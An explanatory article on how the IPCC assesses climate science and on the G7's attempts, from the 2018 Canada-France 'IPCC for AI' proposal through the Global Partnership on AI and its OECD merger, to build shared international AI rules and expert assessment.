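# An Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for AI: proposals for an international expert body and the G7's search for shared rules

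## How the climate panel works and what the G7 can do

An "IPCC for AI" usually means an international body of experts that would assess research on artificial intelligence for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research. Canada and France proposed one in 2018, and in August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Over the same years the G7, a forum of seven rich democracies in which the European Union also takes part, has tried to get governments and companies to accept common rules for AI.

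Agreeing on evidence is different from agreeing on rules. A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows and how certain those findings are. A rule sets out what a government or company must do, or has promised to do. Governments can agree that a risk is real but disagree about who should pay to reduce it. They can also sign common rules while experts are still debating how large the risk is. In climate policy, the IPCC writes the assessments, and the countries that belong to the UN climate treaties make the rules. Researchers disagree about how well this arrangement would suit AI, but most of the proposals borrow from it or react against it.

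### Who does what inside the IPCC

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Its authors read what other scientists have published and judge what it shows as a whole, but the panel does no research of its own.

The name is a little misleading, because the panel itself is a meeting of governments. Any country that belongs to the UN or the WMO can join, and 195 had done so by 2021, according to the *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend UN environmental talks. Under the IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013), government representatives make all major decisions in plenary meetings. They also elect a bureau of climate experts from every region to steer the work for one assessment cycle. A permanent secretariat in Geneva supports them.

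The climate panel divides its assessments among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting climate change, mainly by cutting emissions. Each group produces one volume, and a shorter synthesis report then combines their findings.

Scientists come in as authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the bureau of each working group picks from those lists, though it may also choose people whom nobody nominated. The IPCC does not pay its authors. The IPCC's written procedures (2013) then take a report through these steps:

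1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline. The plenary decides whether to go ahead, and agrees the outline, the schedule and the budget.
2. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks.
3. The authors revise, and governments and experts comment on the second draft for at least another eight weeks.
4. Governments send a last round of written comments on the summary for policymakers, the short text at the front of the volume.
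5. Governments meet and approve that summary line by line.

In the IPCC, "approval" of a summary means that governments have discussed and agreed every line. The chapters behind the summary get only "acceptance", which means that governments regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without having gone through them line by line. Each full volume therefore carries a notice that the working group has accepted it "but not approved in detail". The chapters' authors remain responsible for their content. The draft *Summary for Policymakers* that governments received before the 2021 session ran to 38 pages, while the full report had 1,300 pages and 234 authors from 66 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

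### How authors state what they are sure of

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales that authors must use to describe uncertainty, and the sixth report kept both. The first assigns numbers to words for likelihood.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
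| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In the climate panel's reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The ranges overlap on purpose (anything "very likely" is also "likely"), and their boundaries are somewhat fuzzy. "About as likely as not" means roughly even odds, and authors are not supposed to use it when they just don't know the probability.

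The other scale is for confidence, in five steps from "very low" to "very high". An author team rates its confidence in a finding by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement across the evidence and among experts is low, medium or high. Confidence differs from probability, so if many good studies all put the chance of an event near one half, a team could have high confidence that the event is about as likely as not. If authors give a likelihood with less than high confidence, they should state that confidence too. Where the evidence is overwhelming, Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to drop the qualifiers and state a finding as fact.

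Fixed terms let a reader follow a finding from one report to the next. In 1995 the IPCC wrote only of a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and in 2007 it raised this to "very likely". In 2013 it said human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the middle of the 20th century, using an additional term that means a probability of 95% or more.

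### One sentence, from outline to approval

The next version of that finding went through the whole procedure. Governments approved the chapter outlines for the sixth assessment at a plenary in Montreal in September 2017. Authors then wrote drafts and revised them after experts and governments had reviewed them. By July 2021, the opening statement of Working Group I's draft summary included the words "human influence has warmed the climate system". About 300 delegates then went through the summary over 11 meeting days, online because of the pandemic.

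The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the debate over the sentence. Luxembourg, supported by France, the United Kingdom, Jamaica and others, proposed strengthening it to "observed warming of the climate system is unequivocally caused by human influence". Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed this. The authors offered a version containing "unequivocal", which further talks changed to "human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India argued that confidence was not the same for the air, the sea and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the French climate scientist who co-chaired the working group, replied that this was a statement of fact, and the authors backed her. Saudi Arabia accepted the compromise after a small editorial change. The findings in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) open with "It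 is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

Some governments pushed for firmer wording here, although people often assume that governments weaken the science at this stage. They got it by giving up the broad phrase "climate system" for three named parts of it where the authors could defend the word. Delegates did not get every change they requested. India asked for human influence to be called the "sole" driver of sea level rise, and the authors explained why the paragraph should stay as it was. France asked for a graph of greenhouse gas concentrations, but did not get it and had its request recorded in the meeting record.

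A few paragraphs below the headline, the authors gave a best estimate that people had warmed the planet's surface by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. Their "likely" range was 0.8–1.3°C, meaning they saw at least a 66% chance that the true figure lay within it. The United States asked how the authors had arrived at a best estimate, and other delegates tidied the wording around it, but in the Bulletin's account nobody tried to change the numbers.

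As a last step, after governments approve the summary, the authors adjust the chapters to match it. *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (IPCC, 2021) lists that year's edits, which include inserting the word "illustrative" before "scenarios". The procedures allow changes of substance at this point only where consistency with the summary requires them. Although the step can look backwards, the summary must already agree with the factual content of the chapters.

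### What approval buys and what it costs

This laborious procedure mainly gives governments a text that none of them can easily disown. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a scholarly chapter on the panel, quotes and then critiques the IPCC's claim that by endorsing its reports "governments acknowledge the authority of their scientific content". A delegation that agreed to "unequivocal" in August 2021 was in a weak position to call the cause of warming an open question at the Glasgow climate summit that November. No government would have been answerable for the same sentence if a purely scientific academy had written it, though the academy could have done so sooner.

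One drawback of this process is that it is slow. The IPCC finished its first five assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007 and 2014, and its sixth in 2023. A cycle usually takes six or seven years, and the last took longer. Approval meetings take only a couple of weeks per volume. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and to the review rounds that make approval possible.

Bargaining in 2021 made some of the text more exact and some of it less. After complaints about vagueness, the authors added that the growing season in parts of the Northern Hemisphere had lengthened by up to two days per decade. But a list of the regions where weather that favours fires had become more frequent was replaced with "some regions of all inhabited continents". *Politics of Approval*, another scholarly chapter, adds that the struggle is easiest to see in the approval session but starts earlier. Before that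 session, governments take part in electing the bureau, settling the outline, nominating authors and reviewing drafts.

Consensus also lets a few determined countries delay everyone else. The panel's principles require members to use "all best endeavours" to agree. If they cannot agree on a report's content, they record their differing views; if the dispute is over procedure, they can fall back on the WMO's regulations, which provide for votes. Even with that option, the current cycle has run into a deadlock.

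### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The plenary has to agree a schedule for each assessment, and since January 2024 it has failed six times to agree one for the seventh assessment's three working group reports. The dispute is over whether the reports should be ready in time for the next "global stocktake", a formal five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. This second stocktake ends at a UN summit in late 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) describes two camps. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports finished in 2028 so that they can inform the stocktake. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review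 and let more countries take part.

Governments came to Addis Ababa in October 2026 for what many saw as the last chance to settle the matter in time. They left with four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
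| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, a group sympathetic to the slower pace, points out that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. By then, even the two fastest options would have delivered only the physical science report. The reports on impacts and on cutting emissions would arrive for the political phase at the end of the year. They would still be useful then, though less so than the term "stocktake-aligned" suggests.

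Countries' arguments are hard to separate from their motives. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute that favours the 2028 date, says many countries with fossil fuel interests had already fought to keep IPCC conclusions out of the first stocktake. But the complaint about capacity also has a real basis. Before the talks resumed online in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part.

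By then governments were also arguing about the budget. Some objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour one timetable, and the budget was already under pressure after the United States withdrew, as Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) noted in March. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the funds it has. Early on 4 December, governments settled on a partial budget for 2027, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. They postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a plenary in Singapore in March 2027.

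Skea said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments decided before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's earlier *Q&A* (2026) on Addis Ababa. If he was right, the countries that wanted a slower pace have probably already got it, even though the plenary never voted for it.

### From assessments to treaties

The fight over dates makes sense only because IPCC reports matter to negotiations held elsewhere. The panel itself makes no rules. In a 2010 statement on its principles, the IPCC described its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its authors may therefore write that limiting warming to a given level requires a given cut in emissions, but not that governments ought to make the cut.

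Governments then take the findings into the treaty talks. Climate Analytics credits the first assessment, in 1990, with helping to start the process that led to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. It credits the fifth with a major push towards the Paris Agreement, which was made under that convention. It is hard to prove how much a report influenced a treaty, because the same governments were involved in both. Governments also use the talks to request reports. The 2015 conference that adopted the Paris Agreement invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. In October 2018 governments approved a summary of that report, which concluded that staying within the limit was still possible but would take "unprecedented" transitions in all aspects of society.

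The IPCC comes closest to writing rules in its guidelines for counting national greenhouse gas emissions. The guidelines set out methods and don't bind anyone on their own. They became compulsory for countries in the Paris Agreement because those countries decided in 2018 that everyone should report using the 2006 edition.

### What the G7 can do

An expert panel for AI would likewise need someone else to make the rules. One candidate is the G7, which consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The G7 grew out of a meeting of six leaders in France in 1975 and is much less formal than the IPCC. No treaty founded it, and it has no secretariat, headquarters or budget of its own.

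The G7 presidency passes to a different member country each year (the European Union does not take a turn). Canada held it in 2025 and France in 2026. The country in the chair hosts the leaders' summit and the ministers' meetings, and the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts beforehand. The host largely chooses what the meetings discuss, so the group can take up a new subject quickly but may drop it the next year if the new host has other interests.

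A G7 summit usually produces a communiqué, a joint statement that every member has to accept. It has political weight but no legal force. Within hours of the June 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, President Trump withdrew American support for the communiqué by tweet, and the G7 had no procedure to stop him or penalise the United States.

The G7 cannot pass laws, but its members can pass their own and agree to make them compatible. They can also give a task to an existing body with more staff or members, or create a new one. In 1989 the G7 summit in Paris set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but most countries have since written them into national law, in part because banks grow wary of countries that the task force puts on its lists. The G7 has some similar leverage over AI because most of the leading AI companies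 outside China are based in member countries. China is not a member, so G7 agreements do not bind it.

### Voluntary codes and binding treaties

Countries can set shared rules through a voluntary code or a binding treaty. A voluntary code is a set of commitments that governments or companies accept, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Drafters can finish a code in months, address it directly to companies, and revise it when the technology changes. Any force it has comes from publicity, customers who ask companies to follow it, or a legislature that later copies it into law.

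A binding treaty normally obliges a state under international law only after the state has ratified it, not just signed it, and the treaty has entered into force. Ratifying means formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in parliament, and a treaty usually enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. This can be slow. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for rich countries, in 1997, and it took effect in 2005. Such treaties also bind states rather than companies, so a government that wants one to apply to AI developers generally needs a domestic law as well.

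A single text can mix the two forms. The Paris Agreement legally requires each country to submit a climate plan every five years, but not to meet the target in it. States can also withdraw from binding agreements. Canada was far off its Kyoto Protocol target when it gave formal notice of withdrawal in December 2011, and it left a year later without facing a penalty.

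## The French and Canadian panel and the partnership it became, 2018 to 2026

On 7 June 2018, the day before the Charlevoix summit opened, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada and President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for AI research results and good practice. Two of their ministers, Navdeep Bains and Frédérique Vidal, put their names to the one-page proposal, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*.

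The group would consist of government experts, joined by recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. It had to be able to work independently, supported by a "small permanent structure". Its task was to analyse "the scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" needed to understand where AI was heading and what its use would lead to. The ministers did not mention the IPCC, but whoever drafted their statement had probably read the panel's principles, which give it the task of assessing "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" about climate change.

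A task force would work out the details by the end of 2018, and Canada and France would share the results within the G7. In the study group, officials and people from outside government would do the analysis together, whereas the IPCC keeps its government delegations apart from the scientists who write its reports.

### Macron compares it to the climate panel

Macron made the comparison himself a few months later, in a speech on 12 November 2018 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, held that year in Paris. He promised to use France's 2019 presidency of the G7 to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence" (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*).

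Macron promised the AI panel near the end of a long speech that was mostly about regulating the internet, including hate speech, terrorist videos, copyright and tax. He contrasted a "Californian" internet, run by private companies that nobody elected, with a Chinese one that the state controls. He wanted a third path, in which democratic governments would write rules with companies and civil society, and the panel was part of that plan.

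Macron's "IPCC" would have a "large scope" and work with civil society, top scientists and "all the innovators here today". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compares and advises on economic policy, would help it follow innovation, and UNESCO would help with ethics. Macron said there could be no genuine IPCC for AI without ethics. He planned to bring specialists together in mid-2019 to prepare for the panel.

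The IPCC has some experience with ethics. Its reports on cutting emissions have discussed what different ideas of fairness imply for sharing the cost, without choosing among them. Macron drew on the IPCC's reputation, but at that stage he did not explain how his panel would handle competing ethical views, review drafts or get governments to agree on the result.

### The mandate of December 2018

The study group became the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) and received a proposed mandate at a G7 conference on AI in Montréal on 6 December 2018. Trudeau announced it with Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, according to McIntyre's *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (2018). The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the mandate.

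The panel's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", and its analysis would also "guide AI policy development". The IPCC tries not to prescribe policy, but the IPAI had no such restriction. The panel also assumed that countries would and should adopt AI. That was reasonable for two governments with national AI strategies, but slightly awkward for a body that might have to judge whether some uses were too dangerous.

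Under the mandate, the IPAI would "produce reports and assessments, at the request of its members". The panel had no duty to examine a topic its members never asked about, and the mandate did not define who the members were or how many of them had to make a request. Governments also commission reports from the IPCC, through its plenary, but the IPCC has a regular cycle of assessments too, and a member that dislikes a topic can delay the work but can't easily prevent it.

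The panel would also set up "working group(s) or other multistakeholder mechanisms". "Multistakeholder" here means that companies, researchers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Each IPCC working group writes a volume of the assessment, but the only task the IPAI mandate named for its groups was to share information, "among other things".

Its subject matter was very broad. Canada and France wanted the panel to consider AI from six perspectives:

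- scientific and technological advances
- economic transformation
- respect for human rights
- "the collective and society"
- geopolitical developments
- cultural diversity

They added eight sample themes, including privacy, the future of work, trust in AI and access to data. None was about accidents with advanced systems or people losing control of them, which became a central concern in later proposals. These priorities were fairly normal in 2018, when most public debate about AI was about jobs, personal data and biased decisions.

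The panel would also monitor work at the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN, identify gaps and help to coordinate. It was therefore partly an assessment body and partly a coordinator of other people's initiatives, and the mandate did not set which job would take priority if money or time ran short.

Industry and civil society would be part of the panel. At the IPCC, companies' associations and campaign groups can attend meetings as observers, nominate authors and comment on drafts, but they do not sit in the plenary as members. There was a decent argument for involving them more closely in the case of AI, because companies were already doing much of the leading research and did not publish all of it, so a panel without them might have assessed outdated technology. But companies would then help to guide an assessment of their own products, and the mandate contained no rule on conflicts of interest.

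### The declaration of May 2019

G7 digital ministers discussed the IPAI in Paris on 15 May 2019. According to the *Chair's Summary*, Canada and France received expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union. The United States attended the meeting but is the only G7 member missing from that list. France, as chair, passed the question to the sherpas to work on before the Biarritz summit in August.

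The next day Bains and Cédric O, who had taken over from Mahjoubi, published a declaration "for discussion". The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists ten values that participants would commit to. Several would be hard to object to, such as international scientific collaboration and closing digital divides. Others were more selective, such as the commitments to base their approach to AI on human rights and to "promote and protect democratic values, processes and institutions".

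Ministers also described the IPAI's structure for the first time. It would have a steering committee, a secretariat and working groups on topics such as the future of work. Once a year it would convene a "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary", which, unlike the IPCC's plenary, would be a conference of experts.

The two governments may not have had quite the same thing in mind. In Canada's English release, Cédric O called for "an international platform". In the French government's English version, *Canada and France work with international community to support the responsible use* (2019), published on a ministry's site, he called for "an international expertise". The government's French text also described the panel as a group of experts, G2IA for short. The difference in wording could easily be a translator's choice. Still, a platform brings people together, while a group of experts is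 supposed to inform them, and the published plans allowed for both.

### What the plan left out of the climate panel

By mid-2019 Canada and France had published enough to set their design beside the IPCC's.

| Feature | IPCC | IPAI, as published in 2018 and 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can join | Any country in the UN or the WMO | Participants that commit to ten shared values |
| What starts a report | A plenary decision, within a regular cycle | A request from members |
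| Who writes it | Unpaid authors, whom the bureaus select mostly from nominations | Experts from science, industry, civil society and government; no selection rule |
| Review of drafts | Two rounds, with governments joining in the second | No rule |
| Approval | Governments agree the summary line by line | No rule |
| Uncertainty | Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence | No rule |
| Plenary | Government representatives, who take the decisions | An annual conference of experts |
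| Relation to policy | Relevant, but not prescriptive | To "guide AI policy development" |

Some of the empty cells are understandable, because the mandate was a short announcement and the IPCC itself adopted its present principles only in 1998, ten years after its founding. The IPAI could have written review rules or borrowed the IPCC's likelihood scales once it had staff. But no published version of the plan included rounds of outside review, line-by-line approval or fixed terms for uncertainty.

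Canada and France chose to design a group of like-minded countries. The IPCC does not require its members to share values, so countries as different as Saudi Arabia and Luxembourg could argue over the same sentence in 2021. A like-minded group can agree faster, but its findings would not have committed China, which already had some of the world's leading AI companies and researchers.

The "IPCC" label also had critics who thought the climate panel was a poor model for AI. In *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* (2018), Eline Chivot argued that the model suits climate science because there is an objective truth to find. She did not think a panel could resolve ethical questions about AI, or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for progress. Chivot wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. She wanted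 the G7 to focus on joint research instead, and noted that the EU was already taking part in several similar exercises.

Chivot's argument is strong against the part of the plan that Macron cared about most. No review of the literature can settle whether a city should accept more surveillance to get less crime. But researchers can measure how often a face recognition system picks out the wrong person, and what happened to employment in firms that automated. The IPCC deals with a similar mixture. It estimates the cost of cutting emissions and leaves governments to decide whether to pay. Her argument is more a reason to separate the two kinds of question, which the IPAI mandate did not do, than a reason to have no panel.

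### Biarritz, where the panel became a partnership

Canada and France had planned to launch the IPAI formally at the G7 summit in Biarritz. Instead, on 26 August 2019, the G7 leaders gave the project half a sentence near the end of their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). They "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, which they credit to Canada and France, along with "other related initiatives". Diplomats choose such verbs carefully, and "acknowledge" committed the G7 to nothing. In the next sentence, the leaders used a warmer verb, "welcome", for the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI.

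The English name no longer included the word "panel", which had echoed the IPCC, but the French government kept making the comparison. A month later, Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told members of parliament that the Biarritz summit had led to an agreement, supported by G7 members, to create "this IPCC of artificial intelligence" (*ce « GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle »*). He said it would supply independent expertise from around the world to inform democratic debate and decisions about the technology's direction (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019).

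That was a generous reading of "acknowledge", since the leaders' only real commitment on the subject was to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", in order to share research results and bring international initiatives together. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades governments on whether they keep their summit promises. Its *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) gave all seven countries and the EU full marks on this one. It would have been difficult to fail, because full marks required only three of four actions, such as exploring ways to share results or good practice.

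The founders went ahead without the United States. On 6 September 2019 Canada and Quebec announced a centre of expertise in Montréal. The federal government promised it 10 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Quebec promised another 5 million. In late October France hosted a forum in Paris, expecting about 300 scientists. Macron announced there that the partnership would have a second centre in Paris, under the French computer science institute Inria, and a secretariat at the OECD. By January 2020 the six willing G7 countries were holding talks every two weeks with several other countries.

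### Why Washington said no

The Trump administration was the only G7 government to stay out. It argued that focusing so much on regulation would hold back American innovation, according to the Associated Press report *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (Inquirer, 2020). Officials gave their fullest explanation in an interview with Wired, summarised in Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* (January 2020).

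Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer at the White House, feared the group "could be too heavy-handed". She considered it unethical to "squash down" the technology to the point where people would not want to use it. She also thought the new body would repeat what the OECD was already doing. After meeting her superior, Michael Kratsios, Cédric O said there was "a common consensus but for one country". He had some sympathy with the worry about slowing American companies, but thought China had shown what harm AI could do.

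A panel whose advice bound no one could still seem heavy-handed if a legislature might turn that advice into law. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, had promised to start on AI legislation in her first hundred days. Guidance from a respected international panel might have strengthened the case for strict European rules, which American companies would have had to follow in Europe whatever Washington thought of them. Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that the United States had reason to join because American firms could end up following rules that the rest of the G7 had written without their government's involvement.

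Parker's complaint about duplication has held up better. The OECD had adopted its own recommendation on AI, with United States support, in May 2019, the same month as the IPAI declaration. It also had analysts and an established budget, and it regularly compared national policies. It lacked a panel of independent scientists to assess the research, and Canada and France could have answered Parker by promising one. Instead they placed their secretariat at the OECD and gave the partnership topics that overlapped with the OECD's.

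### Why Washington changed its mind

The United States, which held the G7 presidency that year, joined on 28 May 2020 at a virtual meeting of G7 science and technology ministers. Continuing to block the project would have meant doing so as chair. Kratsios gave two public reasons for the reversal.

Kratsios gave two reasons for the United States joining the partnership. The first was that the project had changed. He told the Associated Press that American negotiators had insisted it must not become a "standard-setting or policy-making body". The second was China. He told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In an opinion piece that the White House reposted as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he wrote that countries faced a "stark choice" about which vision of AI would prevail after the pandemic,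 and described the colour codes that decided who in China could go out and who had to quarantine. According to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, he admitted that the administration was usually sceptical of multilateral agreements but said that this one mattered as a check on China.

Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) suggested that American officials feared China would have too much influence "in the group" if the US stayed out. This seems doubtful, since China was not a member and nobody had proposed admitting it. Kratsios's own examples were about the UN, and he seems to have wanted a separate club of democracies that could offer an alternative.

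It is tempting to conclude that the United States killed the IPCC for AI, but I'd put only part of the weight there.

Kratsios's condition would not have ruled out a body like the IPCC, which does not set standards or make policy either. The 2018 mandate had already left out most of what makes an IPCC report authoritative. But American pressure probably removed what remained of the ambition to guide policy. Once Washington had presented the partnership as a counterweight to China, inviting China became much less likely.

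### How the partnership worked

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) formally began on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied work, according to their text in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. That text did not include the mandate's line about reports and assessments at the request of members.

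Experts from industry, universities, civil society and governments worked in four groups. The Montréal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and on data governance, and the Paris centre supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The centres provided staff and research help for what the founders called "practical projects" and organised the annual meeting of experts. Members also wanted to know how AI could help against COVID-19 in the short term.

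Digital Watch Observatory's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* describes two governing bodies above the working groups. A steering committee of five governments and six non-government representatives drew up work plans. Its non-government majority gave people from outside government a larger role than the IPCC ever has, but a council of member governments made the major decisions, including who could join.

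Membership grew quickly at first. The GPAI had 25 members by the end of 2021 and 29 a year later, with Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye among the newcomers. The GPAI was then a wider group than the G7 but still had only a small fraction of the IPCC's 195 members.

### Projects instead of assessments

The working groups published a good deal. In 2021 the GPAI published recommendations to governments on using AI against climate change, in time for the Glasgow summit. In 2022 it published principles for fair work with AI. In 2023 experts from its responsible AI group argued that companies should not release a powerful text generator to the public without a tool that can detect its output.

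Experts had to read existing research to write these papers, and the one on detection tools made a specific proposal that a legislator could use. But the papers were recommendations on chosen topics. The GPAI did not regularly report what researchers across the field had found and how sure they were, and its member governments did not meet to agree on the findings of such a report. Its work therefore never met the definition of a scientific assessment, which is what Macron had advertised in 2018.

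Money may have been a limit, though it is probably not the main explanation. The Canadian and Quebec commitments come to 3 million Canadian dollars a year, for one of the two centres. The IPCC's central budget is also small, at several million Swiss francs a year, which is enough because it doesn't pay its hundreds of authors, whose governments or universities cover their time. A GPAI assessment would have needed donated labour too, and scientists give theirs to the IPCC partly because governments have promised to read the result line by line.

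The GPAI had experts who could have led an assessment, but it never gave them that task. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, was one of the first co-chairs of its group on responsible AI.

Defenders of the partnership can reply that this criticism holds it to a promise that others made. The founders said in June 2020 that they wanted practical projects, and the partnership produced some. An employer that wants to introduce AI without a fight with its staff may find a set of principles more useful than a thousand-page review. Starting small with countries that trust one another also has some merit, and the United States would almost certainly not have joined a more ambitious body in 2020.

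This is a fair defence of the GPAI as its members launched it, but it does little to answer the original question of where governments should go for a shared view of the evidence. Governments gave their answer in November 2023, when those at the Bletchley summit in Britain backed a new expert report on advanced AI. Many of them already belonged to the GPAI and could have asked it for one. But China was also at Bletchley, and Beijing would have found it harder to accept a report from a partnership that had presented itself as a club of democracies.

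### The merger with the OECD

On 3 July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the GPAI and the OECD announced that they would combine their work on AI. According to the OECD's release, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the new partnership had 44 member countries on six continents. These were all 38 OECD members and six other GPAI members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The partnership kept the name "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence", which now also covered the OECD's AI programme.

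The merger might have left the six countries outside the OECD with less say than its members. The OECD (2024) proposed that all members of the new structure should have an "equal footing" and decide on working methods by consensus. But the partnership would follow the OECD's rules of procedure, including those for the budget and the programme of work, and non-members such as India and Brazil had no part in writing the organisation's general rules.

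Experts remained a separate group, below a plenary and the other governing bodies. Japan had by then added a third support centre to those in Montréal and Paris. According to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), the organisers of the December 2024 meeting asked members to exchange views on developments in AI, identify solutions and set out a vision for the merged partnership, but the listed tasks did not include assessing the science.

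Five years earlier Parker had warned that the new body would duplicate the OECD. Before the merger, the GPAI had run projects that the OECD would probably not have started, but its members evidently decided that they did not need two organisations with overlapping topics, overlapping membership and the same address in Paris.

### Its position in 2026

The GPAI has continued to grow since the merger, though China is still not a member. Its ministerial council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, co-chaired by ministers from Singapore and South Korea (GPAI, 2026). Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said that day that Malta and Saudi Arabia were joining, bringing the total to 46 countries (Digital Watch Observatory, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026). Saudi Arabia would have been an unlikely signatory of the 2019 declaration, which promised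 to protect democratic institutions.

The partnership's formal structure has moved a little closer to the IPCC's. It now has a plenary that meets twice a year, and according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, this plenary approves the work programme, decides on new members and endorses "policy outputs". Governments in the IPCC also approve its work programme, but the final product they approve is a summary of scientific findings, while the GPAI's plenary endorses policy advice.

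The OECD collects evidence that an assessment panel could use. Cormann reported that the monthly average of AI incidents and hazards in its database had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. The database counts what the media report, so some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention to AI and from more people using it. Governments might want a panel of scientists to work out how much of the rise reflects greater danger.

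The G7 now uses the partnership for more administrative work. Companies that follow the G7's voluntary code for advanced AI can publish reports on what they are doing. In 2026 the G7 noted that many more companies were taking part, with support from the OECD "through the Global Partnership on AI".

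## The G7's common principles and the Hiroshima code, 2016 to 2025

The G7 first discussed shared guidelines for AI developers in 2016, seven years before its voluntary code for advanced AI of October 2023. Its information and communication technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016, their first meeting in 21 years. The host, Sanae Takaichi, who was then Japan's communications minister and became prime minister in 2025, gave them a one-page paper.

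The *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed eight principles for people who develop AI: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. "Controllability" meant that humans could control an AI system connected to a network, and "transparency" that they could explain and verify its behaviour. The ministry modelled its principles on the OECD's privacy and security guidelines. Those are also voluntary, but many countries have drawn on the 1980 privacy guidelines in their own data protection laws, so Japan could hope that its AI principles would influence national laws in a similar way.

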